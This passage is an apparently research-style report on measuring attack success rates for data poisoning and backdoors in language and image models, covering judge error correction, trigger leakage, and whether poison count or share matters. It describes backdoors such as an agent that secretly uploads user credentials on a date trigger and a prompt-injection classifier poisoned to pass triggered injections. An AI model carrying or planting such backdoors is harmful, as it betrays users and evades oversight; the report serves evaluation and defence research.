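Even a model that never misbehaves can have an ASR above zero if the judge makes mistakes. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Write a for the true success rate. A fraction a of the attempts are real successes, and the judge counts TPR of them. The remaining 1 − a are failures, and the judge counts FPR of those. Adding the two gives

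expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues give this formula for jailbreaks, but it doesn't depend on how the attacker got the model to misbehave. The table applies it to a hypothetical judge with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.10.

| True success rate | Expected ASR |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 5% | 14.3% |
| 23.5% | 30% |
| 50% | 52.5% |
| 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 90% | 86.5% |
| 100% | 95% |

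With this judge, a harmless model scores 10%, and an attack that works 5% of the time looks almost three times as effective as it is. At high success rates the measured rate is too low, because the judge misses some real successes and there are few failures left to miscount. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the errors cancel out when the true rate equals FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR), where FPR and TPR are the judge's false and true positive rates. For this judge, that is two-thirds.

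Solving the formula for a gives a correction:

a = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For a measured rate of 30%, the corrected rate is 0.20 / 0.85, or about 23.5%. The method dates from 1978, when Rogan and Gladen used it to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Lee and colleagues apply it to language models acting as judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same correction.

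The judge's error rates aren't known in advance, so researchers have to estimate them from a calibration set, a sample of outputs that people have also labelled. If the invented judge's FPR were 5%, the measured 30% would correct to 27.8%, and if it were 15%, to 18.8%. Lee and colleagues consider a weaker judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3. For that judge, a measured rate of 30% corrects to zero. Even with unlimited test outputs, they would need about 200 human labels to get a confidence interval narrower than ten percentage points.

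The correction divides by TPR − FPR, so it becomes less stable as the judge gets worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends reporting this difference, known as Youden's J, before trusting a corrected score. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses, and it can vary with the model under evaluation. On biology questions from a standard benchmark, one judge had a J of 0.38 for answers from one model and 0.09 for answers from another. Using one model's calibration for both produced a confident estimate that pointed in the wrong direction.

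Comparing a clean model with a poisoned one raises the same problem. If the judge has the same error rates on both, then

measured difference = (TPR − FPR) × true difference

Subtracting a clean model's score from the poisoned model's removes the baseline and part of the judge's error, even if nobody has measured the judge's false positive rate. The false positives cancel out, and the remaining error only shrinks the difference between the two models. With the invented judge, a true difference of 50 points would appear as 42.5. But this works only if the judge is equally reliable on both models' outputs, which is doubtful when the poison changes how a model writes.

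### Garbled text and unequal errors

Suppose two poisoned models both truly comply with 10% of triggered harmful requests. One writes fluently, and the judge's FPR on its outputs is 10%. The other often produces broken text, which the judge is more likely to misclassify as compliance, so the FPR on its outputs is 30%. With a TPR of 0.95 for both, the measured rates are 18.5% and 36.5%. The second attack appears about twice as successful only because the judge's FPR is higher on its outputs. Correcting both scores with the fluent model's error rates would widen the gap, giving 10% and 31%.

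This sort of error does occur. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study whose judge flagged replies containing only markers for an unknown word or the end of a text, until the researchers filtered them out. They also suspect that attacks using strings of nonsense characters cause more rambling, invented answers, which common judges tend to count as successes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with about 6,600 human labels on jailbreak outputs. It found that the judges' accuracy was close to chance and named distorted text as one cause. Its labelled sample contained only outputs that another judge had flagged as harmful, which excluded easy refusals that would have raised the judges' accuracy. But in one comparison, the attack with the highest score had the lowest score after a correction for false positives.

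A judge can also miss successful attacks because the writing is unusual. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested common safety judges and found that the share of harmful outputs a judge missed rose by up to 24 percentage points when the outputs were changed, for example in style. The measured success rate could therefore be too low for a backdoor that makes a model comply but also makes its wording odd.

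A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still make the comparison between them unfair. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both systems have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet one system scores 46% and the other 60%. These figures imply that the judge has a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.76 and a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.16 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second. The judge errs equally often on both, but on the second system most of its errors are failures counted as successes. Researchers can catch this by having people label a sample from each system and reporting TPR and FPR separately.

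### Is the trigger responsible?

A low baseline from a clean model shows that the poison had an effect, but the poison might have made the poisoned model misbehave even without the trigger. Testers need to run the poisoned model without the trigger to find out whether the trigger matters. *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (2026) reports scores for the same harmful requests without the trigger ("Clean ASR") and with it ("Trigger ASR"). "Clean" describes only the prompt, as both scores come from the poisoned model. If both are high, the training has damaged the model's safety generally.

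In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), most poisoned models almost never produced the attacker's output without the trigger. The exception was a backdoor for harmful requests, which scored 89% with the trigger and 18% without it. The paper attributes the 18% to the model's own tendency to comply with such requests. If so, a model trained without poison should also score about 18% on the same requests. A much lower score would mean that the poison had made the model more likely to comply even without the trigger.

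*Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) trained a separate poisoned model for each of several candidate triggers and found severe leakage with some of them. When the trigger was one of certain medical phrases, the model showed the planted behaviour on 28% to 29% of inputs that did *not* contain the phrase. A model poisoned to behave that way all the time, with no trigger, did so on 32%. The medical phrases had hardly confined the behaviour, and measuring the success rate only on triggered inputs would have missed this.

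A model can also pass the test without a trigger and still react to anything unusual. Chen and colleagues check for this with the wrong-key rate, which they measure using a pattern different from the trigger. They leave out faces that really belong to the target person, so correct recognitions don't count as false activations. The rate was 0% for each kind of attack on which they report the test. The strength of this evidence depends on the wrong keys, because a backdoor that ignores a completely different picture may still respond to a similar pair of glasses.

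Near-trigger accuracy is a stricter test because it uses phrases chosen to resemble the trigger. It measures how often the model correctly ignores them, so an accuracy of 97% means a false activation rate of 3%. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model to comply with harmful requests only after a trigger and found that near-trigger accuracy stayed high, so the model had learned to respond to something close to the exact phrase.

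When the trigger is a person's voice, other people's voices are the near-triggers. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) tested backdoors in speech models on speakers who resembled the target in sound, gender or accent. False activations were rare for random speakers but more common for some similar ones. On one model, all 22 false activations by speakers with the target's accent came from just two people. An average over all speakers would hide how imprecise the backdoor was for those two voices and make it look slightly imprecise for everyone.

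These tests also need a baseline. In experiments by Shen and colleagues, a clean BERT model gave the attacker's label to about 80% of film reviews rewritten in a biblical style. A model with a backdoor that responded only to poetry would therefore probably still have a wrong-key rate of around 80% on biblical sentences. The rewriting would cause that high rate, and only testing a clean model on the same sentences could show this.

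Some attacks have no trigger and target a whole task, such as writing poems. The corresponding check for these attacks is the spillover rate, the share of outputs on other tasks that contain the attacker's content. In the tests reported in *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026), this rate averaged 0.47% and never exceeded 6.6%.

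## How does the rate rise as poisoned points are added?

The baseline rate is the ASR with no poisoned points. When researchers train a series of models with more and more poisoned points, keeping the clean data and training method the same, ASR usually follows an S-shaped curve. The first poisoned points have little effect, then the rate rises steeply over a fairly narrow range of counts and levels off, often close to 100%.

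Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, measured such a curve in unusually small steps. Lelle trained a small language model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, to recognise prompt injections, which are inputs that try to override an AI system's instructions. Lelle kept all 546 clean training examples and added poisoned points, each an injection with a trigger phrase in front of it and the label "benign". ASR was the share of 60 test injections that the model labelled benign when they carried the trigger.

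| Poison count | Runs | Mean ASR | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.7% | – |
| 10 | 1 | 1.7% | – |
| 15 | 3 | 31.1% | 8.6 points |
| 17 | 3 | 39.4% | 7.9 points |
| 19 | 3 | 56.1% | 5.5 points |
| 21 | 3 | 78.9% | 15.5 points |
| 22 | 3 | 68.9% | 21.7 points |
| 23 | 3 | 91.7% | 2.4 points |
| 25 | 1 | 100% | – |
| 50 | 1 | 100% | – |

With up to 10 poisoned points, the model let through at most one of the 60 triggered injections, no more than the model trained without poison. Another 13 poisoned points would have been enough to raise the rate above 90%. A rate at the baseline is therefore weak evidence that the training data is clean.

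Between 15 and 23 poisoned points, each extra point raised the success rate by 7 to 8 percentage points on average. Differences between attacks are easiest to see in this range, but the results are also least stable. The rate was lower at 22 points than at 21, probably by chance, because each figure averages only three runs and the runs differed widely.

How abrupt the rise looks depends on how widely spaced the tested counts are. Lelle's first experiment tried only 0, 3, 5, 10, 25 and 50 points, and ASR jumped from 1.7% to 100% between 10 and 25. With the finer steps, the rise was gradual. Souly and colleagues used wide spacing in their largest experiments, which trained models from scratch to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked with 250 and 500, so the threshold for that attack could be anywhere between 100 and 250.

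Some published curves instead track ASR as a model trains. In their English-to-German experiment, Souly and colleagues plotted ASR against the number of poisoned points each model had seen so far. Further along such a curve, the model has also seen more clean data and taken more training steps. Lelle's curve compares separately trained models, so it comes closer to showing what an attacker gains by planting more poison.

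### What a rate near the ceiling can't show

Khan and Abusaqer tested their white-square trigger on handwritten digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small clothing images. They used three simple classifiers and poison shares of 5%, 10% and 20% (400, 800 and 1,600 of the 8,000 training images). All 18 success rates were between 96.67% and 100%. For logistic regression on the digits, the rates were 98.56%, 98.89% and 98.84%, and the last two differ by about one test image.

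All of these measurements are from the flat top of the curve. They show that 400 poisoned images are enough for this attack, but not whether 40 would be. They would also be a poor basis for comparing attacks. If one attack needs 20 poisoned points to reach 90% and another needs 300, a test with 400 points might give both a rate of 99%.

A more informative summary is the number of poisoned points needed to reach a stated rate, such as 50% or 90%. In Lelle's experiment, the mean rate first passed 50% at 19 points and 90% at 23. Lelle then repeated the experiment on a larger model of the same family, with 7 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion. The larger model's rate reached 58% with only 5 points, when the smaller model's was still 0%, and levelled off by 15. Testing only at 25 points would have made the two models look equally vulnerable.

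The number of poisoned points needed to reach a given success rate depends on the whole set-up, so the two have to be reported together. Lelle trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. With 25 poisoned points, the standard adapter reached 100%, but a smaller one reached only 52.8%. A longer trigger made of common words gave 79.4% with the same number of points. The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, can matter even more. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German, the number of points needed to exceed 80% rose from 20 to 90 as they reduced the learning-rate setting from 16 to 1.

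### SilentCall: 161 runs around a threshold

In *SilentCall*, the most detailed study of whether individual runs succeed, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to work as agents that run commands for a user. The trigger was a date in 2026 in the model's instructions. The attack aimed to make the agent respond to the trigger by running the requested command together with a malicious one that uploaded the user's credentials. ASR was the fraction of 1,000 triggered conversations in which the agent issued the malicious command. Models fine-tuned only on clean conversations had a baseline ASR of 0%, while the study's main poisoned models had an ASR of at least 99.6%.

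To find out how much poison this required, Pallakonda and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, 161 times. Each run used between 25 and 3,181 poisoned conversations and between 795 and 3,181 clean ones. Where the outcome was uncertain, they repeated each combination with four random seeds. They counted the backdoor as installed if the run's ASR was at least 90%.

No run with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations met that standard, however many clean ones there were. Installation became common from about 1,000 poisoned conversations. The backdoor was installed in 63 of the 161 runs, but this isn't an estimate of how often the attack works, because the researchers chose which counts to test and repeated runs mainly near the threshold.

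Near the threshold, the success rate depended on the random seed. Four runs trained on the same 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean conversations had success rates of 99.7%, 99.6%, 88.6% and 23.1%. Their final training losses, which measure how well a model fits its training data, were within 0.007 of each other, so nobody could have told from the losses which runs had produced a reliable backdoor.

Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned points determines whether a backdoor is installed but not how strong it is once installed. This result is partly due to their definition. If "installed" means an ASR of at least 90%, the ASRs of installed backdoors can't differ by more than ten points. The run at 88.6% counts as a failure, just like the run at 23.1%, but would have counted as a success with a threshold of 85%. The runs tend towards extremes but are not strictly all-or-nothing.

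The number of successful runs also didn't rise with every increase in poison. The researchers attribute this to the seeds, and they don't give an installation probability for each combination because four runs are too few for a useful estimate.

Adding poison can also make a backdoor fire without its trigger, which ASR doesn't measure. When the poisoned conversations outnumbered the clean ones, 20 of the 27 models with an installed backdoor issued the malicious command on more than 2% of untriggered prompts, compared with 5 of 36 otherwise. An attacker who kept adding poison could therefore make the backdoor much easier to notice while its ASR stayed above 90%.

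### When the average describes no run

If three of five runs with the same poison count have an ASR of 95% and the other two have an ASR of 2%, the mean is 57.8%, which is not close to any of the runs. In the real SilentCall example, the mean of the four runs is 77.8%, and the nearest run is more than ten points away.

If every run either installs the backdoor or fails, the mean depends on three quantities. Write n for the poison count, q(n) for the chance that a run with n poisoned points installs the backdoor, h for the ASR of a run in which it is installed, and b for the baseline rate. Then

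mean ASR = q(n) × h + (1 − q(n)) × b

In the illustration, q(n) is 60%, h is 95% and b is 2%, so the mean is 57% + 0.8% = 57.8%. If only q(n) changes as the attacker adds poison, the mean can rise smoothly from 2% to 95% even though each model's rate is either 2% or 95%. A smooth curve of averages is therefore not evidence that each model becomes gradually more compromised.

The formula also works in reverse:

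q(n) = (mean ASR − b) / (h − b)

This recovers the 60% only if the runs fall into two groups. The SilentCall run, at 23.1%, fits neither, since it is far above the 0% baseline and far below the installed runs.

The spread between runs helps distinguish the two kinds of curve. At 19 poisoned points, Lelle's mean was 56.1%. If each run had scored either 0% or 100%, the standard deviation would have been about 50 percentage points, but it was 5.5. Each model had a backdoor that worked on roughly half the injections, so the mean describes all three fairly. At 22 poisoned points, the standard deviation was 21.7 percentage points, which is wide but still less than half of what all-or-nothing runs would have produced.

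An attacker can retry a backdoor that works on half the inputs, but retrying doesn't help against a model in which installation failed. Researchers can show which case a mean of 50% describes by listing each run's result, or by reporting the share of runs above a stated threshold alongside the mean.

It is unclear why the two experiments behaved so differently. Lelle attributes the wide spread around 22 points to the choice of which injections to poison, some being more effective than others. But each of Lelle's seeds also set the adapter's starting weights and the order of the training data, so the experiment can't separate these causes. The choice of examples can't be the reason in SilentCall, because runs with the same counts used the same data. The required behaviour may also matter. Lelle's classifier only had to change one label, which it might do earlier for some injections than for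 others, whereas SilentCall's agent had to learn to produce an additional command. Neither study tested this explanation.

### Where the curves differ

Not every curve gets close to 100%, and attacks with the same number of poisoned points can reach very different rates. *Thought-Transfer* fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on 1,000 problems with worked reasoning. The attack uses no trigger. It changes the reasoning in the poisoned points but keeps the correct final answers, in order to make the model misbehave on a topic that doesn't appear in the training data. In one version, the goal was to make the model recommend a fictional chemistry textbook. Most of the rise came with the first 10 poisoned points (a 1% share), which took the rate from 0% to 79%. At a 2% share, it was over 80%.

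The same 10 points had less effect when the attacker wanted something else:

| Attacker's goal | ASR with 10 poisoned points in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Recommend a fictional chemistry textbook | 79% |
| Recommend a particular VPN service | 69% |
| Give a false account of a chemistry concept | 43% |
| Overstate the anonymity that VPNs provide | 22% |

In a separate experiment on 20,000 programming examples, also with 1% poisoned, the model imported the wrong software library 98% of the time. *Thought-Transfer* suggests that false claims are harder to plant because they compete with correct information the model has already learned. That is plausible, but measurements at a single number of poisoned points can't show whether the harder goals need more poison to reach 80% or would level off at a lower rate however much the attacker adds.

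ASR sometimes seems to plateau at a low level. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) tested seven poison shares, from 0.5% to 10%, on three text datasets. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned points keep their correct labels, which makes them harder to spot but gives the attacker less control. On IMDB, a dataset of film reviews, ASR was close to 100% at a share of just 1% to 2%. On a hate-speech dataset, it rose from 0% at the lowest share to only 60% at the highest, with shrinking gains beyond 5%. No share tested on that dataset reached 90%, so extrapolating the number of poisoned points needed to get there would be guesswork.

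Other clean-label attacks were still weak at shares where many attacks have levelled off. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), which tests a defence, reports ASRs of 48.18% and 1.78% for two of them when 10% of the target class was poisoned. The researchers raised the share to 50% of that class to have stronger attacks to defend against. (These are shares of one class. In a dataset with ten equal classes, 10% of the target class is 1% of the data.)

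At the other extreme, *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) mathematically analyzes attacks that use a single poisoned point. The long flat start in Lelle's and SilentCall's results is therefore not a general law. Earlier theoretical bounds on success rates were of little use at such low counts. According to the same paper, some were tighter when poison made up a large part of the training set, and others assumed a constant number of poisoned points that could be very large.

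### Is a fitted curve justified?

Souly and colleagues used a program that searches for simple equations to describe their results. For the German-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, with n now standing for the size of the training set and β for the poison count, it found

ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

With no poisoned points, the exponent is 1 and the rate is 2/n, or 0.2% for 1,000 examples. Each poisoned point multiplies the exponent by 0.9, so the exponent shrinks towards 0 and the rate approaches 100%. The curve is S-shaped, and its average error on the measured rates was under one percentage point.

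However, the printed equation is a poor guide to the poison count an attacker needs. For 1,000 training examples, it gives an ASR of 80% at about 32 poisoned points, while the experiments reached that level between 50 and 90. Rounding may be the reason. If the 0.9 was rounded from a number close to 0.95, the predicted count doubles to about 65. The equation for a Llama model has a different problem. It levels off at 86%, but a Llama model that the researchers trained with 100 poisoned points among 1,000 scored 96%.

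Souly and colleagues warn that many functions look alike over the range they studied, and that adding or removing a few measurements can change the fitted equation. A fitted curve is reasonable for estimating the rate between two tested counts, but it is much less reliable outside the tested range, particularly at the low counts where the rise begins.

General degradation, which has no ASR, follows a different kind of curve. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on partly corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The damage roughly followed a power law:

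damage ≈ C × (poison share)^a

Such a curve has no ceiling, but ASR can't exceed 100%, so it could describe at most the rising part of an ASR curve. Even for degradation, both C and a changed during training and with model size, so a fit for one model can't simply be applied to a larger one.

A theory of how models learn from poison would be a better justification for a particular curve than a close fit. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, derive one for a very simple case. The data consists of two overlapping clouds of points, one for each class. The attacker takes a share π of one class, shifts those points in a fixed direction (the trigger) and gives them the other class's label. Write A for the size of the shift and S for the distance from the centre of each cloud to the midpoint between them, both measured relative to the ordinary scatter of the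 points. For a linear classifier, a small share of poison and a strong trigger that is unrelated to the difference between the classes, they find

ASR = Φ( −S + ((1 + 2S²)/S) × e/(e + 2) ), with e = π × A²

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. If the trigger stays the same, e is proportional to the poison share. As an own illustration, setting S = 2, which gives a clean accuracy of 97.7%, produces these values:

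| e | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 2.3% | 13.6% | 30.9% | 59.9% | 84.1% | 94.5% | 99.4% |

The S-shape and the ceiling just below 100% follow from the formula. The formula also implies a trade-off between the amount of poison and the strength of the trigger, because the rate depends only on π × A². With a hundredth of the poison, the attacker needs a trigger ten times as strong to get the same rate. If the model can also learn a new feature that detects the trigger, the rate depends on π × A⁴ instead, and the trigger needs to be only about 3.2 times as strong. In experiments on artificial data and three image collections, Seddik and Seddik found that networks able to learn new features needed weaker triggers than networks with fixed features to reach success rates of both 60% and 90%.

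The formula can't account for all the measured curves. Its ceiling is Φ(S + 1/S), and S + 1/S is never less than 2, so the predicted rate always levels off at 97.7% or higher. Something else must have caused the hate-speech curve to flatten around 60%. The theory also assumes unlimited data and a training process with only one possible result, which would make all runs with the same poison identical, so it can't explain why the four SilentCall runs ended between 23.1% and 99.7%.

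## Does the number of poisoned points matter, or their share of the data?

For backdoors in language models, the number of poisoned points has so far predicted attack success much better than their share of the data. For some other attacks, adding clean data makes a fixed number of poisoned points less effective.

Most papers state the attacker's budget as a share of the data. Schwarzschild and colleagues called this the standard measure in 2021, and papers still use it. *Pmeta-TLA* sets its budget as a poisoning rate, and the experiments in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* use a 1% budget by default.

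Large models seem more exposed if the number of poisoned points matters than if their share does. Earlier work on poisoning a language model's pretraining, the long first stage of its training, assumed the attacker controlled about 0.1% of the data. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the average length that Souly and colleagues used. Few attackers could plant that much text, but many could plant a few hundred documents.

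### A fixed share at different dataset sizes

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether the poisoned share of the data is enough to describe an attack on an image classifier. They poisoned 1% of the training images each time but increased the training set from 500 images to the full 50,000 of CIFAR-10, so the number of poisoned images rose from 5 to 500. They tested two single-target attacks and two backdoor attacks, keeping each close to its original set-up.

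| Attack | 5 in 500 | 50 in 5,000 | 200 in 20,000 | 500 in 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision (single-target) | 46% | 63% | 76% | 78% |
| Convex polytope (single-target) | 100% | 88% | 76% | 26% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 6% | 10% | 4% | 92% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 26% | 50% | 56% | 53% |

Each row holds the share fixed, yet the success rate changes by more than the several points expected from random variation, so the share alone doesn't determine success. Schwarzschild and colleagues concluded that researchers can't compare attacks across datasets of different sizes by fixing the percentage of poisoned points.

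The results don't show that the count determines success either. The clean-label backdoor behaves as if it needs a minimum number of poisoned images, somewhere between 200 and 500. But the count alone can't explain why convex polytope became much less successful when the attacker had a hundred times as many poisoned images.

Two further experiments by the same researchers make it possible to hold the count fixed instead. Both used a standardised set-up in which the victim keeps the features of an already trained network and trains only a final linear layer on top. One experiment kept the poison share at 1% while the dataset grew, and the other kept the dataset at 2,500 images while the poison count grew. Some counts occur in both:

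| Poisoned images | Training images | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2,500 | 23% | 24% |
| 50 | 5,000 | 10% | 19% |
| 100 | 2,500 | 59% | 38% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 23% | 19% |
| 250 | 2,500 | 93% | 49% |
| 250 | 25,000 | 14% | 2% |

With 250 poisoned images, feature collision succeeded in 93% of trials on the small dataset and 14% on one ten times as large. In this setting, adding clean data makes the attack less effective. The claim that only the number of poisoned points matters can therefore hold for some kinds of attack at most.

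### 72 language models

Souly and colleagues ran the largest test of whether the number of poisoned points or their share of the data matters. They trained language models from scratch in four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each size was trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the larger models also saw much more data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, which gave eight combinations of model size and data amount. For each combination they tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random through the training data, and repeated every run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

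The poisoned documents paired a trigger with random tokens, so that a model would write gibberish after the trigger. At every model size, the attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked with 250 and 500. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model, so the attack still worked when the poisoned share was about 22 times smaller.

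This headline result is a rise in perplexity, not an attack success rate. Perplexity is a score for how improbable a text is. Souly and colleagues gave each model 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of its output on average. They treated a rise above 50 as a successful attack because the text is noticeably degraded by then. Anthropic, one of the organisations behind the study, nevertheless writes in its summary that the "attack success rate" stayed constant across model sizes.

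The exact threshold makes little difference to the conclusion, because every model trained with 250 or 500 poisoned documents ended with a rise above 200. But counting each attack only as a success hides how much the strength of the effect varied. In Anthropic's published charts, the smallest model ended with a rise of about 240 with 250 documents, while the larger ones ended between roughly 400 and 520. With 500 documents, all four sizes ended between about 355 and 460.

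An average rise also doesn't determine the ASR. A rise of 240 could mean that every output became moderately garbled, or that half rose by 480 and the rest stayed normal. The difference matters to an attacker who needs the trigger to work every time.

### The experiments that measured a success rate

Souly and colleagues did measure ASR in their smaller experiments, where the backdoor made a model switch from English to German or comply with harmful requests. The language-switching tests used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers resumed training from a published version saved halfway through, continued for 300 steps, and varied the poison share from 0.1% to 5%. A run at 0.1% needed 50 times as much data as a run at 5% to include the same number of poisoned points. Even so, success rates were similar after training on the same number of poisoned points.

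They also tested whether clean data seen before the poison matters. They took versions of Pythia that had trained on 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean data (a batch is the group of examples used for one update of the weights), then trained each version on poison alone. All three had a high ASR after four batches of poison, although the last had seen about four times as much clean data as the first.

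The fine-tuning experiments used between 1,000 and 100,000 examples in total. For the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, ASR passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned points at all three dataset sizes tested. Those counts are 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest. The evidence is weakest for the largest dataset, where the researchers trained only one model for most of the counts they tried.

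They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a Llama model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. But for every poisoned example, the training data also contained one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. The number of refusals therefore rose with the amount of poison, not with the size of the dataset, which they made a hundred times larger by adding only harmless examples. A developer who added thousands of extra refusals might dilute the backdoor more effectively, but the experiment didn't test this.

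Placing all the poison at the end of fine-tuning produced an exception. Twenty poisoned points were then too few, although the same number worked at the beginning or mixed in with the clean data. The attacker also needed more poisoned points after 10,000 clean examples than after 1,000, so the amount of earlier clean data mattered here, unlike in the Pythia test. Souly and colleagues had no good explanation, but suggested that the clean fine-tuning may have moved the model's weights to a point from which the backdoor was harder to learn.

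### Many poisoned points in one batch

The number of poisoned points also predicted ASR less reliably when the researchers put many of them in the same batch. In the Pythia experiments, a batch held 1,024 sequences of text, and the researchers poisoned 10%, 25% or 50% of the sequences in some batches. The higher the poisoned share of those batches, the more poisoned points the model needed to reach a given ASR.

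They suspect that a model has to make a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data for the attack to succeed. When 10% of each batch is poisoned, a thousand poisoned sequences are spread over about ten updates, but at 50% they are spread over only two. All the points in a batch contribute to a single change in the weights, so the last few hundred may add little to the effect of the others.

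The difference between the number of poisoned documents and the number of updates that include them matters less in a realistic attack on pretraining. A few hundred poisoned documents scattered among billions of tokens will mostly land in separate batches, so the two numbers are close. The difference matters more for small fine-tuning datasets and for laboratory experiments with high poison shares, where two attacks with the same number of poisoned points can produce very different numbers of poisoned updates.

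### How constant is "near-constant"?

Souly and colleagues describe the number of poisoned documents required as near-constant. The threshold in their main experiment could lie anywhere between 100 and 250, so the smallest model might have needed 101 documents and the largest 250.

If the required number of poisoned points grows in proportion to (dataset size)^g, then the attacker needs a constant number when g is 0 and a constant share of the data when g is 1. The table is this report's own illustration and shows the largest g compatible with each of three comparisons. Each value is the logarithm of the largest possible growth factor in the required number of poisoned points, divided by the logarithm of the growth factor in dataset size.

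| Comparison | Growth in data | Largest possible growth in poison | Largest g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million to 13 billion parameters, threshold between 100 and 250 | 22-fold | 2.5-fold | 0.30 |
| 600 million parameters, half to double data, start of the rise | 4-fold | 1.7-fold | 0.37 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, 80% ASR between 50 and 90 points | 100-fold | 1.8-fold | 0.13 |

A constant share (g = 1) is far outside these limits. If 250 documents are enough today, a dataset a hundred times as large would require 25,000 under a constant share, about 1,000 with g = 0.3, and 250 with g = 0. The practical conclusion therefore holds even if the count isn't strictly constant, because an attacker would still need far fewer documents than a constant share would require.

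The training curves narrow the range further. In the runs with 250 poisoned documents, perplexity began to rise after the 600-million-parameter model had trained on roughly 190 of them, the 2-billion model on about 110, and the two largest models on about 140 to 150 (all estimates read from a chart). The curves show no sign that models trained on more data needed more poisoned documents. With 500 documents, the curves for all four sizes largely overlapped.

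These comparisons change model size and the amount of data together. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which might offset some of the dilution from the extra clean data. Lelle's experiment with adapters fits this explanation, since the larger model needed less poison on the same dataset.

The runs with half and double data separate the effect of data size from that of model size, since the model stays the same size. Across all three data sizes, perplexity began to climb after about 150 to 250 poisoned documents for the 600-million model and 100 to 200 for the 2-billion model. If the attack had needed a fixed share of the data, the starting point would have moved fourfold between half and double data. Both ranges are too narrow for that, but too wide to rule out a modest effect of data size.

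GPT-3.5-turbo gives the tightest limit, because the model was the same throughout and the data grew a hundredfold. The equation that Souly and colleagues fitted to these results also implies that the required count grows very slowly, roughly as the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size. The printed equation gives counts that are too low, probably because one of its numbers was rounded, but that number doesn't affect the ratio between counts. For an ASR of 80%, the ratio suggests that the attacker needs about a sixth more poisoned points for a hundred times as much data. The corresponding equation for Pythia doesn't include the dataset size.

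The number of poisoned points needed can differ between behaviours, even if it is nearly constant for one of them. No SilentCall run with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations produced a reliable backdoor, for example. Anthropic also cautions that the pattern might not hold in models with more than 13 billion parameters, or for more complex behaviours such as writing insecure code.

### Why the count can dominate

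A small calculation, made for this report and far simpler than a neural network, shows how clean data can be irrelevant. Suppose a trained model's existing weights stay fixed and training fits only one new weight, w, for a feature that detects the trigger. The feature has strength t in each of the n poisoned points and is absent from all the clean ones. Without this feature, the model's prediction on a poisoned point differs from the attacker's label by r.

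Ridge regression is a standard method that minimises the sum of squared errors plus a penalty on large weights. Here it chooses w to minimise

n × (r − w t)² + L × w²

where L sets the strength of the penalty. The clean points also have errors, but these don't depend on w because the feature is zero there, so they have no influence on the choice. Setting the derivative to zero gives

w = n t r / (n t² + L)

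On a triggered input, the feature moves the prediction by w × t. As a fraction of the distance r that the attacker needs, this is

n t² / (n t² + L)

With t = 1 and L = 50, 50 poisoned points move the prediction halfway and 450 move it 90% of the way. The result is the same whether the dataset has a thousand clean points or a billion.

The result changes if training minimises the *average* error plus a penalty λ × w². Multiplying everything by the number of training points N turns this back into the earlier problem, but with L = λ × N. The penalty now grows with the dataset, and the fraction becomes

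p t² / (p t² + λ)

where p = n / N is the poison share. With λ = 0.001 and t = 1, the attacker needs 50 poisoned points in a dataset of 50,000 to move the prediction halfway, but 5,000 in a dataset of 5 million.

The share also matters if clean points carry the trigger feature. Let s² be the average squared strength of the feature across clean points, and suppose that it is unrelated to the model's errors on them. With N clean points, the fraction for the summed loss is then

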